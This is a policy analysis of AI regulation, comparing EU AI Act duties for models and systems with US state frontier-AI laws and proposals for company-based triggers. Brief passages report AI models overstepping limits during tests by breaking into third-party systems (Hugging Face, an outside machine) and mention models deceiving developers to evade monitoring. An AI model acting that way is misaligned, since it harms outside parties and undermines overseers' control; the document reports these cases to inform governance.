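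METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, was similarly doubtful about Anthropic's assurances. Anthropic's August risk report, which covered its models as of mid-July, rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings as "low", up from "very low" in February (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, not because of alignment training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

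Jurkovic and colleagues based this fairly brief review only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication but made no redactions, and the conclusions did not change. Those conclusions are less comforting than they may sound, because a model that is safe mainly through lack of ability becomes less safe as it improves.

### Before there is a product

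Korzekwa warned in 2023 about harm during development, and such harm has now occurred. According to Willison, OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face began with a training run for an experimental, unreleased model. Anthropic's four incidents all happened during its regular pre-release tests. A rule that applied only once a company offered a model to customers would have taken effect too late to cover these incidents.

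Such a rule could also encourage companies to keep their most capable models to themselves. In July, Anthropic already had such a model, called Model 2, which it considered slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5 and had no plans to release. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) says that catastrophic harm through customers' use is unlikely compared with harm through internal use. This is plausible, since an AI agent inside the company may work on the company's own code and computers, including those used to train the next model.

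Outsiders also have less evidence about a model that stays inside a company. In March, METR (2026) reviewed the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 and agreed that it was very low, but said it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without major incidents. Model 2 will never have such a record of public use. Even the record of Opus 4.6 was less reassuring than it seemed, because an early version had broken into a third party's machine in January and Anthropic did not find out until August.

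Supporters of system-level governance can fairly reply that internal use is itself a deployment. The employees are the users, and the agents have tools, permissions and a purpose that an inspector can examine. Responsibility is also clear, as it was with Waymo, because the same company trains the model, runs it and decides what it may access. AISI drew a similar lesson from its incident, warning that capable agents may cause harm by exceeding their authority in internal research settings.

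Some of this governance already exists, both inside companies and through outside review. Anthropic reviews models before internal deployment, and after the summer's incidents it extended its monitoring to most internal use of AI agents. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment of the agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR had much greater access later in the year for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk was low but, unlike Anthropic, found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research.

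They could do so only because the companies gave them access, and Anthropic kept the right to redact non-public information. Google decided not to publish its incidents, which shows how much disclosure depends on a developer's willingness. A letter about the Meta incident, published by Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026), calls for federal testing standards and requirements for containment and disclosure. California's SB 53 already requires large developers to address catastrophic risks from internal use.

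The reply shows that system-level rules can cover internal use, but rules that begin at release still would not. A large developer may also run thousands of internal tools, most of them low-risk, and an inspector would have to decide which ones to examine. The inspector could narrow them down using each agent's permissions and the capabilities of the model inside it, so even a rule for internal deployments would probably need to start with some testing of models.

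## The EU AI Act's separate duties for models and systems

The EU's AI Act has one set of duties for AI systems, based mostly on what people use them for, and another for general-purpose models, based on what they can do. The first draft had no rules for models, but the Act now requires developers to test the most capable models they offer in the EU. A firm that builds a dangerous product on someone else's model can still have very few duties under either set.

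### How a law about uses gained a chapter on models

The European Commission proposed the Act in 2021 as a kind of product safety law. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) explains that the proposal sorted AI systems by risk. The proposal would have banned a few uses, set strict requirements for a longer list of high-risk ones, and made chatbots disclose that they were machines. A tool that sorts CVs would have been high-risk, but a spam filter built with the same technique would not have been.

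This works when a provider can state a system's purpose before selling it. An LLM developer can't, because one customer may use the model to sell furniture and another to screen job applicants. Under the proposal, the firm screening applicants would have had nearly all the duties, although only the developer had the training data and the original test results.

The Council, which represents national governments, added general-purpose AI to its version of the Act in December 2022, a week after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The European Parliament added duties for the underlying models in June 2023, and negotiators agreed on a separate chapter for them in December 2023.

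### Duties for systems

The European Commission's *AI Act*, a public guide to the law, lists nine prohibited practices. They include social scoring, scraping the internet for faces to build a recognition database (as Clearview did), and the newly banned deepfake tools. Most of these bans apply regardless of which model is inside the system.

The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) classifies a system as high-risk if it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a surgical robot, or if it serves a listed purpose, such as marking exams, deciding who gets a loan or choosing whom to hire.

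The provider of a high-risk system must manage the system's risks for as long as it is in use, check the training data for errors and bias, write technical documentation, and design the system so that people can oversee it. Before selling the system, the provider must establish that it meets these requirements. For hiring tools and most other listed uses, the provider can do this assessment itself.

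Deployers have fewer duties than providers. According to *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026), they must follow the provider's instructions, have competent people oversee the system, and keep its logs for at least six months. The split makes sense for a hiring tool because the provider can test whether it ranks women lower, but only the employer can give its recruiters enough time to look at the CVs the tool rejected.

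### Duties for models

The Commission's guidelines generally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations and it can generate text, audio, images or video, according to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) reports that an earlier draft suggested 10<sup>22</sup>.

Article 53 gives the provider of such a model four main duties:

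- to keep technical documentation, which the Commission can ask to see
- to give information to companies that build the model into their products
- to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- to publish a summary of the training data

Open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless they pose systemic risk. Systemic risk means the risk of large-scale harms that come from the abilities of the most advanced models and can spread through the many products built on them. The Act presumes that a model has such abilities if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The model's provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, but can argue that the model is an exception.

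Article 55 also requires the provider to evaluate the model, including by attacking it; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; and protect the model against theft and other security threats. These duties also apply to companies based outside the EU (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), which matters because most of the leading developers are American or Chinese.

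Compute is a rough guide to danger, but a developer can estimate it before there is a finished model to test. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. According to Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, the criteria include the model's number of users, its autonomy and "the tools it has access to". Tools are part of a system under most definitions, so this rule for models depends partly on how people use the model.

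### What applies in December 2026

Most of the high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in July the EU postponed them through the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which also banned deepfake tools. The regulation appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports, and took effect on 27 July.

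The EU attributed the delay to unprepared national authorities and late technical standards. The European standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and are still working on the rest.

On 5 December 2026, the position is as follows:

| Rules | Start date | In force now? |
|---|---|---|
| First eight prohibited practices | 2 February 2025 | Yes |
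| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025; the Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026 | Yes, but providers of models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 |
| Telling people that they are dealing with a chatbot, and labelling deepfakes | 2 August 2026 | Yes |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market | Yes |
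| Ban on tools for sexual deepfakes and child abuse material | 2 December 2026 | Yes |
| High-risk systems on the list of uses | 2 December 2027 | No |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2028 | No |

The tier that the EU added last is therefore already in force, while the main part of the original tier will not apply until December 2027. A provider that puts a high-risk system on the market before the rules start can keep selling it without complying until it significantly changes the design. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030, even if their design has not changed.

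The Commission's AI Office enforces the rules for models. According to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026), the Commission can evaluate a model, restrict access to it and fine its provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. National authorities supervise most systems, and the European Data Protection Supervisor oversees those used by EU institutions.

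The Omnibus also has the AI Office supervise a system if the same company or group developed both the system and the general-purpose model inside it, or if the system is part of a very large online platform. Exceptions include AI in regulated products and AI that border authorities provide. The AI Office can therefore examine both ChatGPT and the model inside it, and it is responsible for Grok on X. A national authority would supervise the furniture retailer's chatbot but would have no power over the LLM that the retailer rents.

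### Where the tiers meet

The retailer still needs information about that LLM. Article 53 requires the developer to tell companies that build on its model what the model can and can't do, and to give them the technical details they need to integrate it. In the process Teichmann describes, a company uses this information to assess its product's risks, then writes instructions for whoever deploys it. Both the assessment and the instructions depend on the quality of the developer's information. If the developer leaves something out, the company can complain to the AI Office, which opened a channel for such complaints in August, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

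Article 25 applies when someone changes a system. If an employer uses a general-purpose assistant to rank job applicants, and its provider never meant it for hiring, the employer has turned it into a high-risk system and takes over the provider's duties. The original provider must then share technical documentation and known weaknesses with the employer, and give it access for testing.

The original provider can avoid this obligation by clearly stating that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Many large providers will probably say this in their terms of use. An employer that ignored the restriction would have all the duties of a provider but less of the information needed to carry them out.

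A separate rule in Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components, including the model, to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. The Omnibus introduced fines for breaking these rules, but they also don't start until December 2027, because the EU postponed the part of the Act that contains Article 25.

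A company that fine-tunes a general-purpose model may become the provider of a new one. Teichmann calls the point at which this happens a grey area. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), the change must in principle significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines' simpler indicator is whether the new training used more than a third of the compute used to train the original. Anyone who exceeds that threshold has to document only the change, not the whole model. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* notes that the guidelines are not binding, but that the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

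Article 55 requires providers to reduce systemic risk but does not specify how. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts finished in July 2025, provides the details. Its safety chapter covers four main risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. A developer that signs the Code agrees to decide in advance how much risk is acceptable, test its models and report the results to the AI Office.

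Although the duty applies to a model, the Code accepts safeguards in the system around it. Besides training a model to refuse, its examples include filtering inputs and outputs and giving access only to users the company has checked. OpenAI's biology classifiers and its programme for approved security specialists are system safeguards of this kind.

The Code's risk assessments also take systems into account. Signatories should test a model with tools and scaffolding like those its users or attackers would have, and update their risk report if new tools or extra computation make the model much more capable. This partly answers Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism by making the developer consider how people will use the model, though the developer still has to guess what other companies will build.

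Signing the Code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in the summer of 2025, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. Signatories can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act, but only formal standards can create a legal presumption of compliance. By October 2026, the Commission had not requested any such standards for models.

### One fine-tuned model in two products

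Suppose a large developer trains an LLM with 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and a smaller firm then fine-tunes it with another 10<sup>24</sup> and builds a powerful scaffold around it.

The developer has passed the threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, so it has the duties in both Article 53 and Article 55. The smaller firm would become a model provider if it used more than a third of the original compute, which is 10<sup>25</sup>, but it used a tenth of that. The scaffold doesn't count because building it involved no training.

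If the firm can't find out or estimate how much compute the developer used, the guidelines substitute a third of the 10<sup>25</sup> threshold. The firm is still well below this figure. But it would have had duties if it had done the same fine-tuning on a much smaller model:

| Compute for the original model | Fine-tuning needed to become a model provider | Fine-tuning done | Is the firm a model provider? |
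|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> | More than 10<sup>25</sup> | 10<sup>24</sup> | No |
| Above 10<sup>25</sup>, exact figure unknown | More than about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 10<sup>24</sup> | No |
| 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> | More than about 6.7 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 10<sup>24</sup> | Yes, with duties under Article 53 |

This result is odd if the aim is to find the most dangerous models, since the firm avoids the duties by starting with a more capable one. The rule makes more sense as a measure of who did most of the work on the model. It also spares the great majority of people who fine-tune models, such as the makers of adapters on CivitAI, from writing documentation for the Commission.

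The firm's remaining duties depend on what it sells.

**If the product screens job applicants**, it is a high-risk system and the firm is its provider. The Act exempts some listed tools that do only minor tasks, but not those that profile people, as this one would. From 2 December 2027, the firm must manage the product's risks, check its data for bias and meet the other high-risk requirements. Employers who use the product will have a deployer's duties. The firm will also need a written agreement with the LLM's developer, because the firm can't explain the product's weaknesses without knowing something about the model's.

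If the firm launches the product today, it has about a year before any of this applies, and perhaps longer if it doesn't significantly change the design. That would be hard with an AI product, since switching to a newer LLM would probably count as a significant change. Until then, applicants have some protection under discrimination law and under the EU's data protection rules, which restrict decisions made entirely by machine.

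A product that searches for software flaws is not on the high-risk list. The closest entry covers safety components of critical infrastructure, such as water and electricity supply, but a recital says components used only for cybersecurity do not count. The firm has to help its staff understand AI and tell users they are dealing with a machine, unless that is obvious. It may also have to mark the text the product generates as AI-generated. The Act does not require the firm to test whether the product can break into a company's network.

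| | Applicant screener | Flaw hunter |
|---|---|---|
| Firm's duties as a model provider | None | None |
| Firm's duties as a high-risk provider | From 2 December 2027 | None |
| Customers' duties as high-risk deployers | From 2 December 2027 | None |
| Developer's duties for the original LLM | In force | In force |
| Who supervises the product | National authority | National authority |

The LLM's developer does have to consider cyberattacks under Article 55. If it hosts the model, it can monitor the firm's use and cut off access. If the firm downloaded open weights and runs them on its own computers, the developer may never learn that the scaffold exists. Goemans and colleagues wanted system governance to reach companies like this firm.

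The Commission has limited means of closing this gap. Because the one-third test is only an indicator, the Commission could argue that the fine-tuning greatly increased the model's systemic risk despite using little compute. That argument would fail if the danger came entirely from the scaffold. The Commission can also add uses to the high-risk list, but only within the areas already on it, so a new category for hacking tools would probably need an amendment to the Act.

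Adding tools that find software flaws to the high-risk list might not achieve much. Most people who buy such a tool want to repair their own software, and the high-risk requirements mainly protect people from bad decisions. A requirement to check customers and monitor how they use the tool would address the danger more directly.

### Objections to regulating models at all

In November 2023, shortly before negotiators agreed on the Act's chapter on models, France, Germany and Italy tried to keep binding rules for models out of it. In a joint paper, the three governments argued that the risk lay in how people applied AI, not in the technology, and that developers should follow codes of conduct instead. France and Germany had a commercial reason to prefer light rules, because they were home to the promising AI companies Mistral and Aleph Alpha. But Narayanan and Kapoor, who had no such companies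 to protect, reached a similar view of where most misuse should be stopped.

Teichmann's article proposes assigning duties according to each company's control, ability to foresee harm, benefit and capability. A developer controls the training data and can foresee some harms that would arise in many products, such as help with making malware, while a deployer controls who uses a product and whether anyone checks its output. On this view, the EU needs separate duties for models and systems because neither the developer nor the deployer can do the other's job.

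The reply is stronger for a risk like the nerve agent example than for one that depends mostly on the setting. Evaluating an LLM before release would reveal little about whether a particular employer's recruiters read the CVs it rejects. But the Act doesn't rely on model tests to catch that, at least once the high-risk rules are in force.

In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the Act overregulates high-risk systems and that the Omnibus made mostly cosmetic changes to buy time. This criticism is about the rules for systems, so it gives little support to regulating uses instead of models. Rules for uses apply to every company that builds or buys a hiring tool, including small ones, whereas Article 55 applies only to providers of the most advanced models. Shifting the whole burden to uses could therefore worsen the overregulation Raposo describes.

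### Objections that the model rules are too weak

The compute threshold can miss capable models. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, using 37 billion parameters for each token. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, which gives about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a third of the EU's threshold. DeepSeek-V3.2 builds on that model and is probably still below the threshold, yet it beat Gemini 3 on several benchmarks when it used more tokens. The Commission can designate such a model, but it has to notice the danger first, and by then people may have downloaded the weights.

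The safety duties are also vague. The Code asks developers to use "state of the art" methods to model systemic risks, but Jackson and colleagues point out that it doesn't define the term and that experts haven't agreed on which methods qualify. A developer could choose a weak method and defend it as normal practice. Writing today's methods into law would also be a mistake, because testers are still learning how long a test needs to run. A code is at least easier to revise than the Act.

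A third weakness is that the Act leaves unclear which duties a developer has for a powerful model it hasn't released. The Act generally doesn't cover research and testing before a model reaches the market. A recital exempts some purely internal use but adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties.

This gap became important in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test. Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company's blog post, Yicai reports. He wanted the AI Office to use its powers more actively. However, the Office's powers to investigate and fine model providers began only on 2 August. The Office also has a confidential channel through which people who work with AI providers can report violations.

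The AI Office may not have enough staff to follow up on the information it receives. When its enforcement powers began, the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. They have to keep up with several large developers that each release new models every few months, and a proper test of one model can take weeks. The AI Office can bring in outside experts, and the Omnibus now requires the EU to give it "adequate resources", but the Omnibus doesn't set a budget or number of staff.

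National authorities have also been slow to start. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which office to contact about supervising AI systems. The firm with the flaw hunter would answer to one of these authorities, but the Act contains little that the authority could enforce against the firm.

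## Models, uses or companies in United States law

The EU has one set of duties for models and another for systems. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill with duties only for models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, and Americans have argued since then about whether a model, a use or a company should trigger AI rules. Most of the resulting laws come from the states, because Congress has not yet passed one on advanced AI.

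### SB 1047 and the veto

Senate Bill (SB) 1047 covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the EU's threshold, at a computing cost of at least $100 million. As Ball and Ramakrishnan summarise it, a developer would have had to submit a plan for preventing "critical harms", such as mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage, and take reasonable care to avoid them. The attorney general could have sued a developer whose failure led to such a harm.

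The California AI safety bill that Newsom vetoed would have required developers to be able to turn off the models they controlled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists other provisions of the vetoed bill: annual outside audits, a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, and fines of up to 10% of a model's computing cost for a first violation.

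The bill originally had no cost condition. Its sponsor, state senator Scott Wiener, accepted one after critics pointed out that computing gets cheaper, so a fixed number of operations would eventually cover ordinary models. Suppose 10<sup>26</sup> operations cost $100 million at first and the price halves every two years. Six years later, the same training run would cost $12.5 million, and the law would cover only models trained with at least about 8 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. This keeps the law focused on the leading developers, but it also exempts new models that are at least as capable as those it once covered, even though cheaper training doesn't make a model less dangerous.

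In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill's rules did not depend on whether an AI system would be used in a high-risk setting, help make critical decisions or handle sensitive data. He also warned that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the expensive ones the bill covered, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security.

These two objections call for different remedies. If small models can be dangerous, the legislature should find a better threshold for models, but it need not regulate uses instead. The objection about deployment resembles Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. It is persuasive for software that ranks job applicants but weak for the harms the bill targeted, since someone who wants help with a nerve agent can ask for it in an ordinary chat window.

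Newsom also complained that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. But the duties fell on the companies that trained the models and those that supplied the computing power, so the furniture retailer would have had none.

### The case for regulating companies

OpenAI introduced o1, an LLM that reasons at length before it answers, in the same month that SB 1047 was vetoed. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite it as evidence that training compute was already becoming a poor indicator of danger. A much smaller version, o1-mini, could outperform many leading models at coding, yet it almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold.

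Training compute is also hard to count, because developers now use models to generate training data for other models, and training runs often fail partway and restart from an earlier point. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations on a successful run, 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> on a stretch that failed and 10<sup>25</sup> on generating training data. The total is 1.05 × 10<sup>26</sup> if everything counts and 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> if only the successful run does. Two states with the same threshold but different counting rules could therefore disagree about whether their laws cover this model, and the developer would prefer the smaller figure.

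A legislature could write a law that is triggered by dangerous properties, such as a tendency to deceive, instead of by compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan think this would be worse for now. Researchers still disagree about how to measure such properties, and a company that would be covered only if it found one would have a reason not to look.

Their more basic argument is that some risks do not belong to any single model. A foreign government might steal an algorithmic secret and train its own model with it. An employee might sabotage a company's safety systems. A company might own a very capable agent with no knowledge of bioweapons and a weaker model trained on dangerous biological data. Either might be fairly safe alone, and a rule that required examining each model separately would miss what they could do together.

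Ball and Ramakrishnan have two main objections to rules for uses. First, misalignment can arise during training, and the people who use a model have little ability to detect or fix it, so it makes little sense to put the duty on them when the worry is that the AI might defraud them. Second, rules for uses reach far more companies. Their example is Texas's House Bill 1709, which legislators considered until March 2025. It would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that materially affected people's access to jobs, loans, insurance and similar things. The bill defined "decision" so broadly that an employer advertising a job on social media might have had to assess the algorithm that determined who saw the advertisement.

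Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a small business in this position, though they also say the bill exempted small businesses. A larger employer would still have had the problem. But the example is mainly an argument against a loose definition, because a bill limited to AI that selects or rejects applicants would not cover the advertisement.

They would instead regulate any company that spent more than $1 billion on research and development of general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration. They compare AI to finance, where regulators supervise the bank because a failure in its procedures can make a safe product dangerous overnight. With drugs, regulators approve the product itself because its maker usually cannot make it riskier after it leaves the factory.

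A company trigger also removes the need to decide when an altered model becomes a new one. The law could require a company to report at regular intervals on any dangerous capabilities it has found, and sooner if it makes a decision likely to add a lot of capability. This requirement would apply whether the company called the result a new model, an update or a scaffold.

Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, and his colleagues apply a version of this idea to auditing in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). They argue that auditors should look beyond a company's public products to its internal use of AI, its security and how it makes decisions about safety.

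### What a spending threshold would miss

A company could try to stay under a spending threshold by dividing its research among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat companies under common control as one, and that so few firms work at the frontier that such an attempt would be obvious.

Their answer is weaker to the objection that dangerous capabilities may spread to companies that spend much less. They concede that regulating large developers would then be inadequate, though still necessary, and say they have no very good proposal for everyone else. Like Kapoor and Narayanan, they recommend making critical infrastructure more resilient.

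Their paper gives less attention to two other difficulties. Under the sample law, whether research counts towards the $1 billion depends on whether the project aims at something like general human reasoning. Accountants could dispute how to apply that test to a firm whose engineers work on both chatbots and advertising. The comparison with banks also fits hosted models better than open weights, which are more like a drug that has left the factory because the developer no longer controls them.

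Ball later worked at the White House and is now at OpenAI, one of the companies such a law would cover.

### Three states with one template

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom had experts write *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which recommended an approach it called "trust but verify". SB 53, which he signed exactly a year after the veto, takes that approach. Companies write and publish their own safety rules, and the state can punish a large company for breaking them.

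California's SB 53 combines a threshold for the computation used to train a model with one for the company's revenue. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "frontier developer" as one that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the same developer count towards the total. A "large frontier developer" must also have had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, including the revenue of companies under common control.

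Every frontier developer must publish basic information, such as intended uses, when it releases a model, and must report critical safety incidents. It may not mislead anyone about catastrophic risk or retaliate against safety staff who report a serious danger.

Large frontier developers must also publish and follow a framework that describes how they test for catastrophic capabilities, what safeguards they apply and how they protect unreleased weights. When they release a model, they must summarise their risk assessments.

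New York's legislature initially went further with its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. As the Carnegie Endowment (2025) described it, the act would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. IAPP's *The new frontier* reports that the amendment, signed in March 2026, brought New York into line with California. In the table below, the deadline for incident reports and the maximum fine for a first violation come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026).

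Illinois copied most of the template and restored the audit requirement from SB 1047. Its law is the only one of the three that makes large developers hire independent auditors every year, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains. Some of the law's duties start a year after the rest, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

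| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 29 September 2025 | December 2025 | 6 July 2026 |
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Frontier developer | Over 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Same | Same |
| Large frontier developer | Also over $500 million in revenue | Same | Same |
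| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Internal use | Framework must cover it; regular summaries to the state | Framework must cover it | As in California |
| Annual outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

The provisions on internal use partly address the argument that a model can do harm before anyone sells it. In California, a large developer must review its safeguards before using a model extensively inside the company, and must deal with the risk that the model will get around human oversight. It sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its internal-use assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses. The public can't see these summaries.

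SB 53 also uses a form of marginal risk. Information from a model doesn't count towards catastrophic risk if people can already get it, in much the same form, from a source other than a foundation model (a broadly trained, general-purpose model). A developer therefore can't excuse a dangerous answer by pointing out that a rival's chatbot gives it too, and the baseline for comparison doesn't rise with each release.

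### What the three laws leave out

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, treats SB 53 mainly as a way to gather evidence. It argues that governments may lock in bad policies by acting too early or leave people exposed to serious dangers by waiting, and that disclosure gives them something to base later laws on. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, likewise calls mandated transparency the right starting point, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

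This is a reasonable case for starting with disclosure, but the disclosure has gaps. California's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires a death, an injury or a catastrophe, defined as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage. The break-ins during cybersecurity tests in 2026 apparently caused none of these. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Some of the break-ins might qualify, but a company could plausibly decide that it had nothing to report. The Carnegie report recommends that California make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

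The company also writes the promises it can be fined for breaking, so a vague framework is legally safer than a precise one. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, gives auditors access to unredacted documents and requires them to assess the company's internal controls, which will help to some extent. But their main task is to judge whether the company has complied with the law, including its own framework, and a company could pass even if its capability thresholds were badly chosen.

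The fines are small for companies of this size, since a $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of the revenue of any company large enough to face one. SB 1047 would have allowed a fine of at least $10 million for a first violation involving any model it covered. In California and Illinois, these fines apply only to large frontier developers. Smaller frontier developers have duties without a matching penalty, although their employees can sue over retaliation.

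A revenue threshold can also miss a company that doesn't sell anything. A laboratory could raise $5 billion from investors, train a model with 10<sup>27</sup> operations and use it only to develop the next one. It wouldn't have to publish a framework or send the state any assessments of internal use, because it would have no revenue. It also wouldn't have to publish a transparency report unless it released the model. Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending trigger would cover this company as soon as it spent or planned to spend more than $1 billion in a year.

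California's Department of Technology can help fix such problems, because it must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after, whether to change the definitions. It has to consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will apply, and whether outsiders can check this. Revenue meets both criteria fairly well, at least for companies that publish accounts. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns of the opposite mistake, a definition so broad that it burdens relatively harmless models.

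Politics may limit how much the states can add. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which covers events through June 2026, finds that the strictest state proposals failed while modest ones that resembled existing industry practice became law.

### Colorado and the case for regulating uses

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 instead applied to systems that helped make important decisions about people, such as whether to hire them or lend them money, regardless of the model inside. Both the developers of these systems and the companies that used them had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination.

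Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, reports that the US Justice Department intervened in court against Colorado's law and that the state's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement. Three days later the court blocked enforcement completely. State lawmakers then advanced a bill to replace the law with a narrower one, and in June 2026 Jung expected Governor Jared Polis to sign it. In July, Dunne (2026) wrote in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* that federal pressure had rolled back or narrowed AI legislation in Colorado, Utah and Texas but had not stopped California, New York or Illinois.

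One possible reason is that a rule on uses draws opposition from many employers, banks and insurers, while the frontier laws affect a handful of developers that had already published safety frameworks. But the federal government also chose which laws to fight, so three states are weak evidence about which kind of rule is easier to keep in force.

The case for regulating only uses is that harm usually happens when a model is used, and someone already supervises the setting. A banking regulator knows how lending goes wrong, and discrimination is illegal whether a manager or an LLM does it. Regulating only uses would also let developers experiment without asking permission. The argument is persuasive for lending and hiring.

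The case for regulating uses alone is much weaker when a model breaks into another company's systems during a test, because no industry is using the model yet. Even sympathetic writers tend not to go that far. Howell (2026), in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?*, argues that managing risks in the industries that apply AI is as important as managing those of frontier models, and that developers shouldn't have to do it by themselves. A legislature could accept that argument and still keep SB 53.

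### Three firms and six triggers

Three hypothetical firms differ in size and in how they use AI. A small laboratory trained one model with 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The computing cost $150 million, its research budget for the year was $400 million, and it earned $40 million. A hiring-software firm rents an LLM, trains no models and earns $80 million. A very large company earns $60 billion and spends $4 billion a year on general-purpose AI, but its engineers use computing efficiently, and its best model took only 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train.

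| Trigger | Small laboratory | Hiring-software firm | Giant |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047: over 10<sup>26</sup> operations costing at least $100 million | Yes | No | No |
| Current state laws, basic duties: over 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Yes | No | No |
| Current state laws, full duties: also over $500 million in revenue | No | No | No |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan: over $1 billion a year on AI research | No | No | Yes |
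| Either over 10<sup>26</sup> operations or over $1 billion a year on AI research | Yes | No | Yes |
| Colorado's 2024 law: AI for important decisions about people | Only if it makes or uses such a system | Yes | Only if it makes or uses such a system |

None of the three firms would have to write a safety framework under the current state laws, because the laboratory has too little revenue and the giant used too little compute. The leading American developers probably meet both the revenue and compute thresholds today, so this gap matters less now than it would if efficient training methods became common. The giant would also be covered if it started a larger training run, or if further reinforcement learning raised its present model's total training compute above 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

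A law triggered by either condition would cover both the laboratory and the much larger company. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention such combinations but don't work them out. Under such a law, the laboratory would have the same duties as a company with 1,500 times its revenue, which the revenue condition was meant to prevent. A legislature could require the laboratory to test for dangerous capabilities but exempt it from some of the paperwork.

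Only Colorado's original law plainly covers the hiring firm. In a state with only a frontier law, applicants would have to rely on older discrimination law if the software ranked women lower.

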